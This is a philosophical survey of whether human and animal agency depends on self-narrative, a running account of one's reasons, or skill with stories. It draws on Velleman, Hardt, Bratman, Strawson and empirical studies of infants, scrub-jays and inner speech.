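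He also cited experiments from 1962 to 1987. In one, people who predicted that they would vote were more likely than average to do so. In others, experimenters changed how angrily, shyly or euphorically people behaved by changing what those people believed about their own feelings. Later attempts to repeat the voting and euphoria results had mixed success. Even if the results are sound, showing that self-descriptions can influence behaviour doesn't show that nobody could act without them. Someone who has told an experimenter that she will vote may also vote because she doesn't want to look unreliable.

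### When a good story is not a self-narrative

The woman can make "I'm finishing this bag" true by finishing it, but "I rang my brother on Tuesday" is already either true or false. So the part of her account about the past has to fit what happened.

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman argued that people create their identities by conceiving of themselves in narrative form, and that these narratives must meet two constraints. Under the *articulation constraint*, a person must be able to explain the relevant parts of her narrative when someone asks. Under the *reality constraint*, the narrative must fundamentally cohere with reality, including basic facts about the person and her surroundings.

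In *Agency, Narrative, and Mortality*, Altshuler uses his morning coffee to show how far articulation can go. He may make it without thinking, but if someone asks why, he can say that he slept badly, has some writing to finish, and found that his research suffered when he once gave up coffee for several months. Each of these reasons leads on to other parts of his life. Schechtman thinks actions get their significance in this way, from an implicit sense of a whole life. Velleman asks for much less. He thinks people tell many small stories, some as short as scratching an itch, and never join most of them together. Velleman's theory therefore concerns the running account, while Schechtman's extends to the life story.

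The reality constraint separates a self-narrative from a merely good story. Hiller's *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves* describes a professor in Oregon in 2025 whose supposed self-narrative is about a prince in medieval Spain. The story might make a gripping novel, and the professor might answer every question about the prince's motives, which would satisfy the articulation constraint. But it can't be the professor's self-narrative, because it doesn't match the life the professor is leading.

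An account of one's reasons needs a closer fit than this. Suppose the woman is going to Leeds mainly to escape a deadline at work, but tells her neighbour, and herself, that she is going for her brother's sake. The operation, the train and the hospital bed are all real, so her account fits every fact the neighbour could check, but it still gives the wrong reason. Hiller notes that Schechtman recognised something like this problem, allowing that unacknowledged influences can leave a person's narrative divided and interfere with their identity. Mistakes of this kind may be common, since psychologists have found that people's explanations of their own behaviour can be wrong.

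Velleman's loop adds a further complication, because a mistaken explanation can become true when the agent acts on it. After saying that she is going for her brother's sake, the woman may stay at his bedside instead of going shopping, because leaving would no longer make sense to her. By the evening her explanation may be accurate. A test that compares her explanation with her later behaviour could therefore credit her with reporting a reason she already had, when she acquired it by talking about it.

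### Who is telling the story?

Anyone who says that a narrative creates a self has to explain who the narrative is about before that self exists. Hiller illustrates the problem with an imaginary novel. Its first half follows a character called Eve through a childhood on a farm, an education in the city and travels abroad. The second half reveals that "Eve" was the name of two different women. The first half didn't settle whether Eve was one person, and readers supplied the unity they saw in her. Hiller argues that a self-narrative likewise gets its unified character from a teller or an audience.

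He adds that readers assume characters are like real people unless the story indicates otherwise. So if real people are too disunified to be selves, as he takes Dennett to believe, readers should assume the same about the characters in people's autobiographies. A narrator could declare that her character was unified, but she could just as well declare this about herself without telling a story.

Dennett could accept much of this. He always said that an interpreter supplies the self, as a physicist's theory supplies the centre of gravity. But that makes it less clear why the interpreter has to use a story. In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) keeps the analogy without the narrative. He argues that the self is a centre of psychological gravity, which makes it both simple and useful in explanations.

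The objection does less damage to Velleman, because he doesn't think narrating creates the subject. He compares a person's image of herself to a photograph in an album. It shows one person among others, and it becomes an image of *herself* only when something marks it, as if she had written "This is me" on the back. The same goes for a story about a woman packing for Leeds. It won't move her to get the charger unless she takes it to be about herself. So a self-narrative presupposes *de se* thought and can't be its source.

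On Velleman's theory, narrating gives an existing subject control over what she does, but it doesn't make her the same person over time. He writes that he is the person who cut his finger with a pocketknife in 1959, but not because any single story connects the cut with the letter he is typing. The theory also helps with the worry that if telling the story is itself an action, the agent will need another story in order to tell it. The inclination to keep one's words and behaviour consistent is a motive that, like hunger, works without a prior decision.

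### Does it have to be a story?

The loop shows at most that narrating is one way to be an agent. Velleman has a separate argument, which Ward reconstructs, that agents need something of the kind. Many of our motives can seem alien to us. A man who presses the snooze button for the third time may wish that his desire to get up had won. Even if he wholeheartedly endorses staying in bed, he may then feel ashamed of endorsing it. An agent can step back from any desire and ask whether to side with it, so Velleman looked for a motive that she can't step back from and settled on the drive to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who decided this drive was bad and tried to resist it would be doing what she thought she had most reason to do, and so would still be acting on it. If a surgeon removed it, she could still consider her options and reach a conclusion, but her conclusion would have no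 regular effect on what she did.

This drive needn't have much to do with stories. When Velleman first wrote about narrative, he hoped it would be a friendlier name for the consistency of an agent's behaviour with her beliefs, desires and plans. As Ward recounts, he later accepted that an agent can have one without the other. A doctoral student might carry on with a hopeless thesis because giving up would leave those years without an ending. She is pursuing a satisfying story, but may be acting against everything else she wants. In 2007 Velleman held that someone who didn't care about narrative coherence at all, and managed his life like a stock portfolio, lacked a virtue of practical reason. By 2009 he described pursuing it as to some extent optional, and cited people like Strawson who report no interest in it. Ward responds by starting with the emotional grasp of stories and building practical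 reason out of it.

The seven steps at the half-packed bag support Velleman's later view. The woman needs to know what she wants, what is going on around her and which action her desires and circumstances would explain. She doesn't need a beginning that arouses an emotion or an ending that resolves it. Velleman's theory therefore gives us good reason to think that agents who deliberate need to grasp what they are doing and why, but little reason to think that this grasp must have a plot.

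### Intention as a story for a later self

Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, thinks that consistency with a self-image can't fully explain how an agent acts on it. He discusses Velleman's example of a smoker who gets through a party by imagining that she is a nonsmoker. Once she sees herself that way, lighting a cigarette would make no sense. But she knows that she smokes, and she longs for a cigarette. Consistency explains why a nonsmoker wouldn't light up, but it doesn't explain how she manages to take the part seriously. Hinchman argues that to do so, she has to respond emotionally to a story in which she plays that part.

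His main concern is why intentions last. Suppose the alarm goes off at 5.45 on Thursday, and the woman would choose a later train if she reconsidered. If she does reconsider and changes her mind, the intention is gone and there is no puzzle. But if she doesn't reconsider, it seems rational for her to get up, even from her own point of view at 5.45. Unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, she is free to stay in bed. Hinchman asks how Tuesday's decision can have this authority over the way things look to her on Thursday.

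Hinchman answers that forming an intention is like telling a story. The woman who has to get up on Thursday is a character in the story, and its audience is her still later self, who looks back from what Bratman calls "plan's end". The woman can form the intention only if she expects that, at plan's end, it will make sense to have trusted the intention and got up.

This explains why some intentions seem impossible to form. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you sick for a while but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Since you know that by noon you will have no reason to drink, it seems you can't intend to. Bratman thinks this is because you expect to regret drinking. Hinchman says that you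 can't tell yourself a believable story in which you go through with it, because you know you would look back and feel like an idiot.

He thinks this improves on Bratman because regret alone can mislead. For example, a woman about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents for the rest of her life can still intend to spend a last loving week with them, although she expects to regret it permanently. Her story is for an imagined self who can still appreciate what she owed them, not for the self who will hate them.

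People rarely notice themselves telling such stories, and Hinchman explains this by comparison with a case described by the psychologist Daniel Stern. A mother jiggled her nine-month-old baby in time with his excitement as he played with a toy, and he carried on as if nothing had happened. When Stern's team asked her to jiggle too slowly or too fast, the baby stopped and looked round, so her influence showed only when the timing was wrong. Hinchman suggests that an earlier self influences a later one in the same way, so the woman with the alarm simply gets up when it goes off and notices the story only if she stops believing it.

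But the story may not be essential even here. Hinchman says it rests on a relation of trust between an agent's earlier and later selves. The woman relies on Tuesday's decision as she might let a friend lead her by the arm, without checking every step but ready to stop at any sign that the friend is lost. She has to keep the intention and be sensitive to signs that it was a mistake, such as a message that the operation is off. Hinchman thinks people like us manage this through narrative, but he leaves open whether nonhuman agents, or people less given to emotional empathy, might keep their intentions stable in some other way.

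## Could the ability to understand and make stories be enough?

Hinchman thinks that people like us rely on stories about ourselves. In *Storytelling agents*, Hardt argues that much of human agency doesn't need such stories, because people can act for reasons if they can understand stories, whoever the stories are about. If Hardt is right, the woman's agency depends more on the skill she used to invent the embezzler than on her answer about Leeds.

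### Mental time travel

Hardt starts from a rival idea, that agency is made possible by *mental time travel*, the capacity to relive one's past and imagine one's possible future. The woman travels back when she relives hearing her brother's voice on the phone, and forward when she pictures the ward on Thursday. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued in 2007 that reliving the past serves mainly to help people imagine the future. People combine parts of their memories into situations that have never happened, much as they combine words into new sentences. Someone who once hurt a friend by explaining her anger clumsily can use that memory to imagine how a talk with another friend might go wrong.

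In 2010 the philosophers Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett argued that moral agency depends on mental time travel, the ability to re-experience the past and imagine the future. They thought that agents must understand their lives through time, and that mental time travel lets them respond to more than their present situation. They cited two patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. M.L. could no longer re-experience his past, and he behaved so irresponsibly, particularly as a parent, that he needed supervision. EVR kept evaluating his options and struggled to choose one. Gerrans and Kennett concluded that such patients have lost the "I" to whom a judgement about what to do applies.

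Hardt agrees that mental time travel contributes to agency, but she thinks it is one kind of narrative understanding.

### Hardt's argument

She takes her idea of a story from *Narrative Explanation* (2003), in which Velleman argued that a story must arouse and resolve an emotion. He borrowed an example from the critic Frank Kermode, who pointed out that we hear a clock's repeated sound as "tick-tock", with the tick as a beginning and the tock as an end. Velleman compared fear to the tick, because it can arise without warning and drives people to act, and grief to the tock, because it looks back to something the person loved and doesn't drive her to change what caused it. He concluded that we understand stories "viscerally, with our bodies".

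Hardt's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding a story involves feeling one's way through events. Extra detail isn't enough. If Alysha scratches her nose and has rice and peas for tea while a neighbour listens to the radio, we barely have a story. If she has broken both hands, rubs her itching nose against a wall in frustration, and her brother walks in and teases her, we have one.
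2. These feelings contain a sense of self. Grief registers that *I* have lost something I value, even if I am not thinking about myself. Hardt calls this sense of self "pre-reflective".
3. Understanding a story also takes a system for recombining parts. A twist in a detective novel surprises readers because they had already connected the events in one way and must now connect them in another.
4. Mental time travel has both features. The traveller feels present in events that aren't happening, and she can assemble new ones.
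5. It differs from other narrative understanding only in that the traveller explicitly recognises one of the characters as herself. So it is a species of narrative understanding.
6. Emotions prepare the body for action, as fear prepares it to flee, fight or freeze. So when someone places her present situation in a story, some actions make sense to her and others don't.
7. If she can also reflect on the story and revise it, she is acting for reasons.

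Hardt's example is Sally, who remembers a documentary about refugees and gives money to a friend who is going to volunteer in Dunkirk. She feels sad about what she saw and perhaps hopeful about what the money could do, and in light of those feelings giving feels right. She isn't thinking about her own life. One might object that Sally is swayed by whichever story she heard last, and that she would keep her money if someone told her that refugees get houses before British citizens do. Hardt replies that Sally can check whether this is true. She would then be reflecting on housing, not on herself, and for Hardt it is enough that she could do it.

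This kind of understanding is no longer enough if Sally wants to go to Dunkirk herself next summer. To plan the trip, she has to think of herself as something that will still exist and be able to do things then. But Hardt thinks she can do this in terms of her behaviour, roles and responsibilities, without *metarepresentation*, which here means thinking about one's beliefs and desires as beliefs and desires. Bratman, by contrast, counts reflection on one's own motives among the core features of human agency. Hardt thinks metarepresentation has a narrower use, as when Dean is furious after a whole day with a difficult toddler, but knows his own views about childcare and reminds himself to breathe instead of shouting.

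If mental time travel is a kind of narrative understanding, people should be able to lose it and still understand other stories, but they shouldn't be able to lose narrative understanding altogether and keep mental time travel. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* supports the first prediction, reporting that people with episodic amnesia can put together a story from a picture book. Hardt suspects that M.L. and EVR can't put their situation into any narrative context, and that their trouble with mental time travel is a symptom of this wider problem. She admits that the evidence doesn't show whether her reading or Gerrans and Kennett's is correct.

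The argument is weakest where it infers that things are of the same kind because they share features. Music also takes listeners through a sequence of feelings by recombining parts, but a fugue isn't a story. Hardt could say that narrative understanding consists only of her two features. But then it would be very common, especially as she is inclined to think that all understanding is emotional. Even understanding someone scratching an itch would be slightly narrative, which is very close to Strawson's complaint about making coffee. Hardt answers that a claim can apply to everything without being trivial. For example, saying that everything is made of atoms is informative if one can say what an atom is. This is a fair reply to the charge of triviality, but it makes her view hard to test, since an agent without narrative understanding would be difficult to find.

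### Feeling before reasoning

Ward uses the same account of stories to explain where the drive to act reasonably comes from. By 2009 Velleman thought that people's actions can make sense as part of a story only if they already make psychological sense. The tale of Oedipus would make no sense if we didn't understand, from scene to scene, why he behaved as he did. Ward thinks Velleman has the order backwards.

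Ward's evidence is that babies enjoy peek-a-boo. They anticipate what comes next, and they react differently depending on whether it comes. They can do this before they can reliably pick out intentional actions or grasp that what someone does may not match what she thinks. Ward grants that they don't yet understand a narrative. But he thinks they are already using the ability that adults use to follow one, because they grasp how events connect from how the sequence feels.

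Ward then describes how one might build an agent. It starts as a creature with competing drives and with emotions that direct its attention. It learns familiar sequences of these emotions, and it likes events that follow them and dislikes events that don't. It is also sociable, so it enjoys pleasing others. It grows up among similar creatures who behave in recognisably human ways, and it hears stories about people who do the same. Because the others are happier when they can make sense of what it does, and it wants them to be happy, it will come to want its own behaviour to make sense. Ward thinks this agent is easier to build than Velleman's, because telling an engineer to add a drive to act reasonably is hardly more helpful than telling her to add an immaterial soul.

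This is a sketch of how agency could develop, and Ward leaves its empirical defence for another time. Even if it is right about children, adults might keep the drive after losing the ability to follow stories, just as cyclists keep riding without stabilisers. Ward would probably answer that the adult drive is a trained form of the childhood one, so nobody could keep it after losing that ability. Another problem is that the creature learns to want to make sense to those around it, and a plausible reason would please them just as much as the true one.

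### Stories and sensitivity to reasons

In *Narrative capacity and moral responsibility*, Meghan Griffith, a philosopher at Davidson College, starts from theories on which people are morally responsible only if they are sufficiently sensitive to reasons. She argues that people who couldn't understand and tell stories would miss some of the reasons that moral agents need to notice, or would be bad at weighing the reasons they did notice.

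Suppose the woman with the bag has promised to mind her neighbour's children on Thursday. If she can imagine Thursday from his point of view, she sees him waiting at the door, ringing her, getting no answer and missing his shift. This gives her a reason to warn him tonight. Someone who knew only the rule that people should keep their promises might see a reason to stay at home but miss the reason to warn him before leaving.

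Griffith thinks this also helps explain some cases of diminished blame. On her premises, if someone is poor at following stories through no fault of their own, and so can't see where their action is leading, they are less sensitive to the reasons against it. It would then be fair to blame them less, even if they knew the rule they were breaking. But someone who is good at following stories may see those reasons and still not respond to them. A swindler, for example, may imagine his victim's next ten years in detail and feel no reluctance.

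In psychology, *Conviction Narrative Theory* gives stories a similar role in decisions where people can't reliably estimate the odds of what will happen. According to the theory, people use narratives to explain their evidence, imagine what could happen next, and judge by their feelings which of those futures they want. They also use narratives to justify their choices and persuade others.

People have other tools for this, however. Camp (2024), in *Stories and Selves*, agrees that stories work as templates for action, and adds that they can do so without a life story. But she counts stories as only one kind of *frame*, her term for a device that directs what people notice and how they respond. Labels such as "doctor" and metaphors such as "I am a snowplow" are frames too. The woman might pack because she thinks of herself as a good sister, and "good sister" has no beginning, middle or end.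 So even if Hardt is right that a story can make one action stand out as the thing to do, a label may sometimes do the same.

### The novelist in the kitchen

It is still unclear how a general skill with stories could give an agent the reason for what she is doing now. Suppose a novelist spends the morning writing, then walks to the kitchen and finds herself holding a pair of scissors, with no idea why. Her skill is intact, and she could think of a dozen reasons for a woman to be standing in a kitchen with scissors. With more skill she could think of more reasons, but she still would not know which one was hers.

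To act on a story, the novelist needs to know how it bears on where she is and what she can do. She can't learn this from the sense of self that Hardt finds in narrative understanding either, because that sense comes with every story. When she writes about a drowning, she may feel the fear in her own body, but she stays at her desk because she knows that she isn't the one in the water.

Hardt's best reply is that the novelist has the ability but isn't applying it to her situation, just as someone with perfect eyesight may not see what is behind her. Suppose the novelist looks out of the window and sees a blackbird stuck in the netting over the strawberries. She knows what will happen to it if nobody comes, the thought alarms her, and cutting the net now makes sense to her. Her story is about the bird, and the only self it needs is the minimal *de se* element that Burge found in a dog's memory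 of its bone, which here locates the bird relative to *her*.

This reply explains how she can have a reason for what she does next, but it doesn't recover her reason for coming into the kitchen. It may even make that reason harder to recover. If she is like Ward's creature and wants her behaviour to make sense, she may tell her husband that she came in to rescue the blackbird, and believe it. That is a good reason and seems to explain the scissors, but she picked them up before she saw the bird. To know why she came, she would need to have retained the intention that brought her there.

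Skill with stories may still help people remember their own pasts. In 1984 burning popcorn set off a fire alarm at a college's child study centre, and the psychologist David Pillemer and his colleagues interviewed the children two weeks later. Those aged about four and a half typically mentioned the popcorn, while those aged about three and a half almost never did. Seven years later, nearly a third of the older group could still give an intact account, and none of the younger group could. This suggests that children remember events longer when they understand them as a story at the time. But small children a year apart differ in many other ways, and remembering why everyone left a building isn't the same as remembering one's own reasons for doing something.

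### After the step to planning

The same gap appears in Hardt's example once Sally's action lasts longer than a moment. Hardt says that Sally acts for reasons because she can revise the story behind her action. But suppose she sets up a monthly payment and learns a year later that the film-makers staged the documentary. This discovery will lead her to reconsider the payment only if she still knows that she is paying because of the documentary. If she has forgotten, she can change her mind about the film and still keep paying.

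Hardt concedes most of what a defender of the running account needs in the case of plans. She says that when the time comes, the planner must identify herself as the creature from which people expect certain behaviour at certain points. Being able to tell a story about herself doesn't guarantee that she will. Sally might describe her planned summer in Dunkirk vividly in March and have forgotten the plan by July. Telling the story may help her to go, since *Self-narrative implications for moral self-governance and conscience* argues that self-narratives create a self-fulfilling "momentum". But the same momentum can undermine her if her story is that she always drops out. To get on the ferry, she has to retain the plan, know that it is hers and notice when something changes it. That is already a running account, though a thin one that needn't mention her psychology.

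Hardt's view holds up best for actions in the present. The novelist can have a reason to free the blackbird without a life story or any other story in which she is a character. But even here her skill with stories isn't enough. She also has to see the bird from where she is standing and care what happens to it. If Anscombe is right, she must also know that she is cutting the net, and she doesn't learn that from a story about a bird.

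## Can there be agency with no self-narrative at all?

A blackbird caught in strawberry netting can't follow a story, and nobody supposes that it keeps an account of who it is. But it struggles to get free, pulling one way and then another, and if the net gave, it would stop pulling and fly off. Creatures like this are the easiest cases for philosophers who think that agency needs neither a running account of oneself nor the ability to construct stories. Their view is harder to defend for higher grades of agency.

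### The lowest grade

Burge's argument about memory concerned creatures with minds, but he requires much less for the simplest actions. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009), he described a *primitive agency* that probably extends to single-celled organisms. His examples include swimming, eating, hunting and mating. He said that, roughly, each is functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour, not just from one of its parts.

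Burge's smallest agents include the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. To eat, it turns its whole body until the side with the gullet faces the food, and then the gullet widens. Burge counts the eating as the paramecium's action, but not the widening, because only a part of it does that. For the same reason, he excludes muscle spasms and the small jumps of the eyes in larger animals. He also excludes coughing, sneezing and shivering, which the whole animal does, because they don't normally come from its central capacities. The woman isn't acting if dust from the suitcase makes her cough, but she is if she coughs to get her neighbour's attention.

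It is hard to say what "central" means for a single cell. In an animal with a brain, the central nervous system is the obvious candidate. In a paramecium it might be the nucleus, but the nucleus helps to regulate nearly everything a cell does, so nearly everything would count as action. The nucleus also doesn't directly steer a swimming cell. When many algae turn towards light, sensors in the cell membrane let in charged particles, which change the beat of the appendages that propel the cell. Burge wasn't offering a strict definition, but until someone explains "central" better, we can't use his account to determine exactly where agency begins.

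This problem does little to help the narrative theorist. Even if we exclude algae and paramecia and say that agency starts with fish, we still count many animals that don't tell stories as agents.

A narrative theorist could reply that human action is a different kind of thing, and that the fish is irrelevant. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* offers an answer, starting from the familiar complaint that the standard theory, on which beliefs and desires cause the movement, leaves it unclear how the movement counts as something the whole agent does. Velleman and Bratman both add more sophisticated practical thought to the theory. But these higher capacities presuppose the more basic power to start and control one's own bodily movements, and a theory that hasn't explained that power won't explain it by adding more thought. If this is right, the woman's commentary on her packing may change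 what kind of action it is, but it can't be what makes the movement of her arm an action.

### Animals that act for reasons

A creature that always responded to the same signal in the same way would hardly be acting for reasons. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that many animals are more flexible than this. Their responses depend on what they intend as well as what they perceive, so the same perception can lead to different responses. If one way of getting something fails, an animal can try another, and it can use the same means for different ends. A cat may use a hedge to stalk a bird one day and to hide from a dog the next. Hurley thinks this flexibility is enough for some actions to be reasonable from the animal's own perspective, although the animal can't state its reasons.

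Burge credits animals and infants with less when they watch others act. In a false-belief test, a child sees someone put a toy in a box and leave, and then sees someone else move the toy. Researchers test whether the child expects the first person to search the box. Many conclude that even infants who expect this understand that the person has a false belief. In *Do infants and nonhuman animals attribute mental states?* (2018), Burge argued that infants could pass versions of the test that don't involve language by attributing only target-directed actions and inner states of sensing and striving that don't require a mind. According to *What Do False-Belief Tests Show?*, a response to this argument, biologists attribute these same generic states to snails and ticks.

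Burge's proposal is about how infants understand other people, so it doesn't directly show how they understand themselves. But an infant who has no concept of belief can't explain her reaching for a toy in terms of her beliefs, and she reaches for it anyway. If a running account had to describe the agent's psychology, it would develop too late to explain a child's first actions for reasons.

Some animals can also act on a need they don't yet have. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and their colleagues tested this in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007). Scrub-jays hide food and come back for it later. Over six days, eight birds woke up some mornings in a compartment with breakfast and other mornings in one without. Then one evening the experimenters gave them whole pine nuts, which they could store in either compartment. The birds stored about three times as many in the one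 without breakfast. Since they had not had a chance to store nuts there before, no earlier reward could have taught them to do it.

The jays might have preferred to store food where they had been hungry, so the experimenters ran a version in which both compartments had breakfast, but one always had peanuts and the other always had dog kibble. In the evening, the birds tended to store each food in the compartment where they would otherwise get the other. An inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around might produce the same result, and jays are specially adapted to store food. But if the birds were planning, they were doing it without language. By morning, a hungry jay needs to know only where the nuts are, so the experiment is better evidence that jays look ahead than that they keep track of their reasons.

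### The feeling of doing something

When the woman reaches round the lamp for her charger, it feels different from having her neighbour lift her arm. In *Narrators and Comparators* (2007), Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argued that the feeling of moving her arm herself comes from the same low-level machinery that produces the movement. They were arguing against a kind of view on which the reach feels different because it fits her idea of what she wants and what she is like.

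The *comparator account* works roughly like this:

1. The woman's motor system sends a command to the muscles of her arm and keeps a copy.
2. From the copy, it predicts where her arm will go and what she will see and feel.
3. A moment later, her senses register what her arm actually did.
4. A mechanism called a comparator compares the two. If they match, she experiences the movement as her own action. If her neighbour has bumped her elbow, they don't match, and the jolt feels like something that happened to her.

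The comparator can work without information about who she is or where she is going on Thursday. On Bayne and Pacherie's account, her picture of herself instead shapes her *judgements* about what she has done. Suppose she finds her passport in the bag and can't remember packing it. She may still conclude that she put it there, because in her self-narrative she always packs more than she needs.

Actions that don't fit a person's self-image are a good way to compare the two views. The woman thinks of herself as generous, but halfway through packing she opens the chocolates she bought for her brother and eats four. This doesn't fit her story about herself, and she may struggle to explain it to him, but she still feels that she is the one eating them. The comparator account predicts this feeling, because her hand went where her motor system predicted it would go.

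But the comparator covers only a small part of the running account. Reaching for the charger would feel the same if she were stealing it. From the match she can tell that the reach is going as intended, but not that she is packing, or why. The comparator account also explains the feeling of acting, and perhaps someone could act without that feeling.

### Skill, and whether the account must be verbal

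Narrative theorists might concede that reaching and eating don't require narratives and claim only that narratives guide longer activities. Catriona Mackenzie, a philosopher who develops Velleman's view, gives the example of writing an academic paper. Someone who thinks of herself as writing a paper can make sense of reading, being puzzled and trying to put a thought into words. Looking up the football scores doesn't fit that narrative, so it counts as a failure of agency.

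Menary (2008), in *Embodied Narratives*, thinks a writer's reading and puzzlement can follow on from one another without conforming to any narrative. Learners sometimes try to match their actions to a detailed description, as he did when learning to drive, but an expert driver uses the pedals and gearstick without thinking about them. He could tell a colleague about his drive to work, but the story would soon become pointless if it included each time he pressed the clutch. Menary holds that narratives, properly speaking, are in words, and that people first tell them to one another. Bodily experience and skill come earlier and give narratives something to be about. Three-to-five-year-olds, he notes, tell stories with little sense of time or of different people's perspectives, yet they are active agents.

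Some traditions accept action without self-narrative even more readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Japanese and Buddhist philosophers have discussed action that doesn't require a self, and that on one reading of the *Daode Jing*, a classic Daoist text, the highest forms of human agency are in some sense beyond reason. On a view like this, the driver's lack of commentary might be a sign of his skill.

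But people can exercise a skill well while losing track of its purpose. Suppose a man who drives to the office every weekday sets out on Saturday to take his daughter swimming, and finds himself in the office car park. He changed gear perfectly all the way, but he lost track of where he was going and why. On a weekday the same lapse would have gone unnoticed, because habit would have taken him to the right place. Menary allows for something like this when he says that people sometimes interrupt a skilled activity to remind themselves what they should be doing.

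These reminders need not be in words. People differ a great deal in how much they talk to themselves silently. In a study published in 2008, the psychologists Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt gave thirty students beepers that went off at random, and asked them what they had been experiencing just before each beep. Inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the samples overall, but the share for individual students ranged from none to three-quarters.

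In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared adults who reported very little inner speech with adults who reported a lot, 93 people in all. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. But they were about as good at switching between tasks, such as adding and subtracting. Task switching is the closest of these to having a running account, since a person has to keep track of what she is supposed to be doing now. Many people do this by talking to themselves, and people with little inner speech may have found another way.

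This evidence is limited because Nedergaard and Lupyan sorted people into groups by their own reports, and people who report little inner speech may still have some. Keeping track of sums for a few minutes is also much easier than keeping track of one's reasons for a journey. But anyone who says that a running account consists of inner speech has to explain how people with so little of it get through a day's errands.

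Perhaps an agent can have an explanation without the words for it. *Explaining without language*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a person who works out how a box operates. She can put her explanation into words later, but that doesn't mean she had none before. The post contrasts this with the philosopher Tad Zawidzki's view that people need full-blown language to excuse or justify what they have done. Zawidzki imagines an early human scout who indicates to his group that there is a herd to the north. They go there and find nothing, which puts the scout's reputation at stake. He might lead them to fresh hoofprints to show why he sent them. But it is much harder to see how he could show, without language, that he had honestly mistaken bushes for animals in the dusk. So language may matter more for answering to other people than for knowing one's own reasons.

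### Plans without plots

Bratman's planning theory uses plans rather than stories to explain how an agent's actions fit together over time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he describes intentions as typically parts of larger plans, which are usually incomplete. When the woman decides on Tuesday to go to Leeds, she doesn't yet decide which train to take or what to pack. She doesn't have to reconsider the trip every hour, but she does have to work out how to get there, and she can no longer agree to mind her neighbour's children on Thursday. Bratman thinks rational planners are under pressure to keep their plans consistent with one another and with their beliefs, and to fill in the necessary steps in time.

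Bratman calls general intentions *policies*. The woman may have a policy of visiting relatives who are in hospital. In later work he added policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Someone with a bad temper might have a policy of giving no weight to her anger when she answers emails. She still gets angry, but the policy settles where she stands on her anger, for next month's emails as well as today's. Plans and policies like these connect an agent's present to her past and future without requiring a plot or a satisfying ending.

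But a plan that includes its reason may already be a running account. Suppose the woman's plan records that *she* is going to Leeds, that she has packed the shirts and is now packing the charger, and that the trip is for her brother's operation. The plan covers who is acting, what she is doing and why, and she updates it as she goes. Someone who says she has a plan like this but no running account is probably using "account" to mean "story".

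But many plans include less detail than this, and the reason is often the first thing people forget. That is partly by design, since one advantage of deciding is that you can stop going over your reasons. Suppose that by Thursday the woman retains only her intention to catch the 7.10 to Leeds. She can still get on the train, but, like Sally with her monthly payment, she can't revise her plan sensibly. If she hears on the radio that surgeons in Leeds are on strike, she won't know that this affects her. On Tuesday she could have prepared for some changes by deciding to go unless her brother rang. She could follow that instruction without remembering the reason for the trip, but he might not ring, and she didn't think of a strike.

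So acting on a plan requires less than a full running account. The woman needs to know that the plan is hers, what steps it involves and how far she has got. An agent that never retained its reasons could still follow plans, but it would follow some of them long after they had stopped making sense.

### Lives without stories

Strawson's "Against Narrativity" (2004) is about how people relate to their whole lives. Mackenzie and Poltera's *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (2010) sets out the two claims he opposed. The *descriptive thesis* is that people typically experience their lives as a narrative or a collection of stories. The *ethical thesis* is that understanding oneself this way is essential to a good life and to being fully a person. Strawson thinks the descriptive thesis is false. He thinks the ethical thesis is destructive, partly because it may needlessly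 distress people who live well without such a narrative.

Strawson distinguishes two kinds of people. *Diachronics* feel that the self they are now existed long before today and will still exist long after it. *Episodics*, such as Strawson himself, do not. He accepts that he is the same human being he was decades ago, but by his "self" he means the inner mental presence he experiences himself as being. He says some Episodics may feel that this self lasts about a second, and others that it lasts half an hour, a day or much longer.

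Suppose the woman with the bag is an Episodic. On Thursday morning she knows that she promised her brother she would come, and she can remember doing so "from the inside". But she has no sense that the self now putting on her coat was there on Tuesday. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected that a self lasting three seconds couldn't be a responsible agent or a friend. Strawson answered that an Episodic can still feel responsible for what she has done as a human being, and obliged to keep her promises. She can also love her brother without dwelling on their shared past, because love depends on how she is disposed towards him now.

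Mackenzie and Poltera think that genuinely episodic experience is nothing like this. Their evidence is the memoir of Elyn Saks, a professor of law and psychiatry who has schizophrenia and earned degrees from Oxford and Yale while in and out of psychiatric hospitals. In her psychotic episodes, every sight, sound and thought drew her attention equally. Moments followed one another without connection, and the centre from which she experienced things broke up "like a bad radio signal". One of her recurring delusions was that she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts.

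Mackenzie and Poltera use Saks's case to question whether Strawson's view is coherent. His Episodic can say "I", form long-term intentions and remember his life. They argue that these abilities depend on experiencing events as ordered in time, so it is hard to see how someone who had them could experience himself as lasting about a second. Someone who lacked these abilities would be in Saks's position during her psychosis, trapped in what the psychiatrist James Phillips calls a "stagnant present". Strawson concedes that episodic experience may be associated with depression or dissociation, but he suggests that this is true of Diachronics, and that in an Episodic the symptom might be a stronger sense of continuity.

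Mackenzie and Poltera's reply is mainly about flourishing. Saks suffered terribly and lost touch with her friends, which is a good reason to doubt that every kind of episodic life can go well. They also say that she lost agency because her self-narrative broke down, but this is harder to establish from her case. In psychosis, she also lost the ability to filter what she saw and heard and to tell delusions from reality. Any of these losses could have stopped her acting effectively. To find out what the narrative contributed, we would need someone who lacked it but had these other abilities, which is roughly how Strawson describes himself.

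Her recovery is better evidence that self-understanding affects agency. Saks long believed that medication undermined her authentic self. She later came to see her illness as part of who she was, and could then accept the medication, which gave her more control over her life. She could make individual decisions and pursue an academic career with its deadlines, but larger choices remained difficult, and deciding to get married led her back into psychosis. Mackenzie and Poltera conclude that she is partially autonomous, and that autonomy requires a self-narrative that extends over time.

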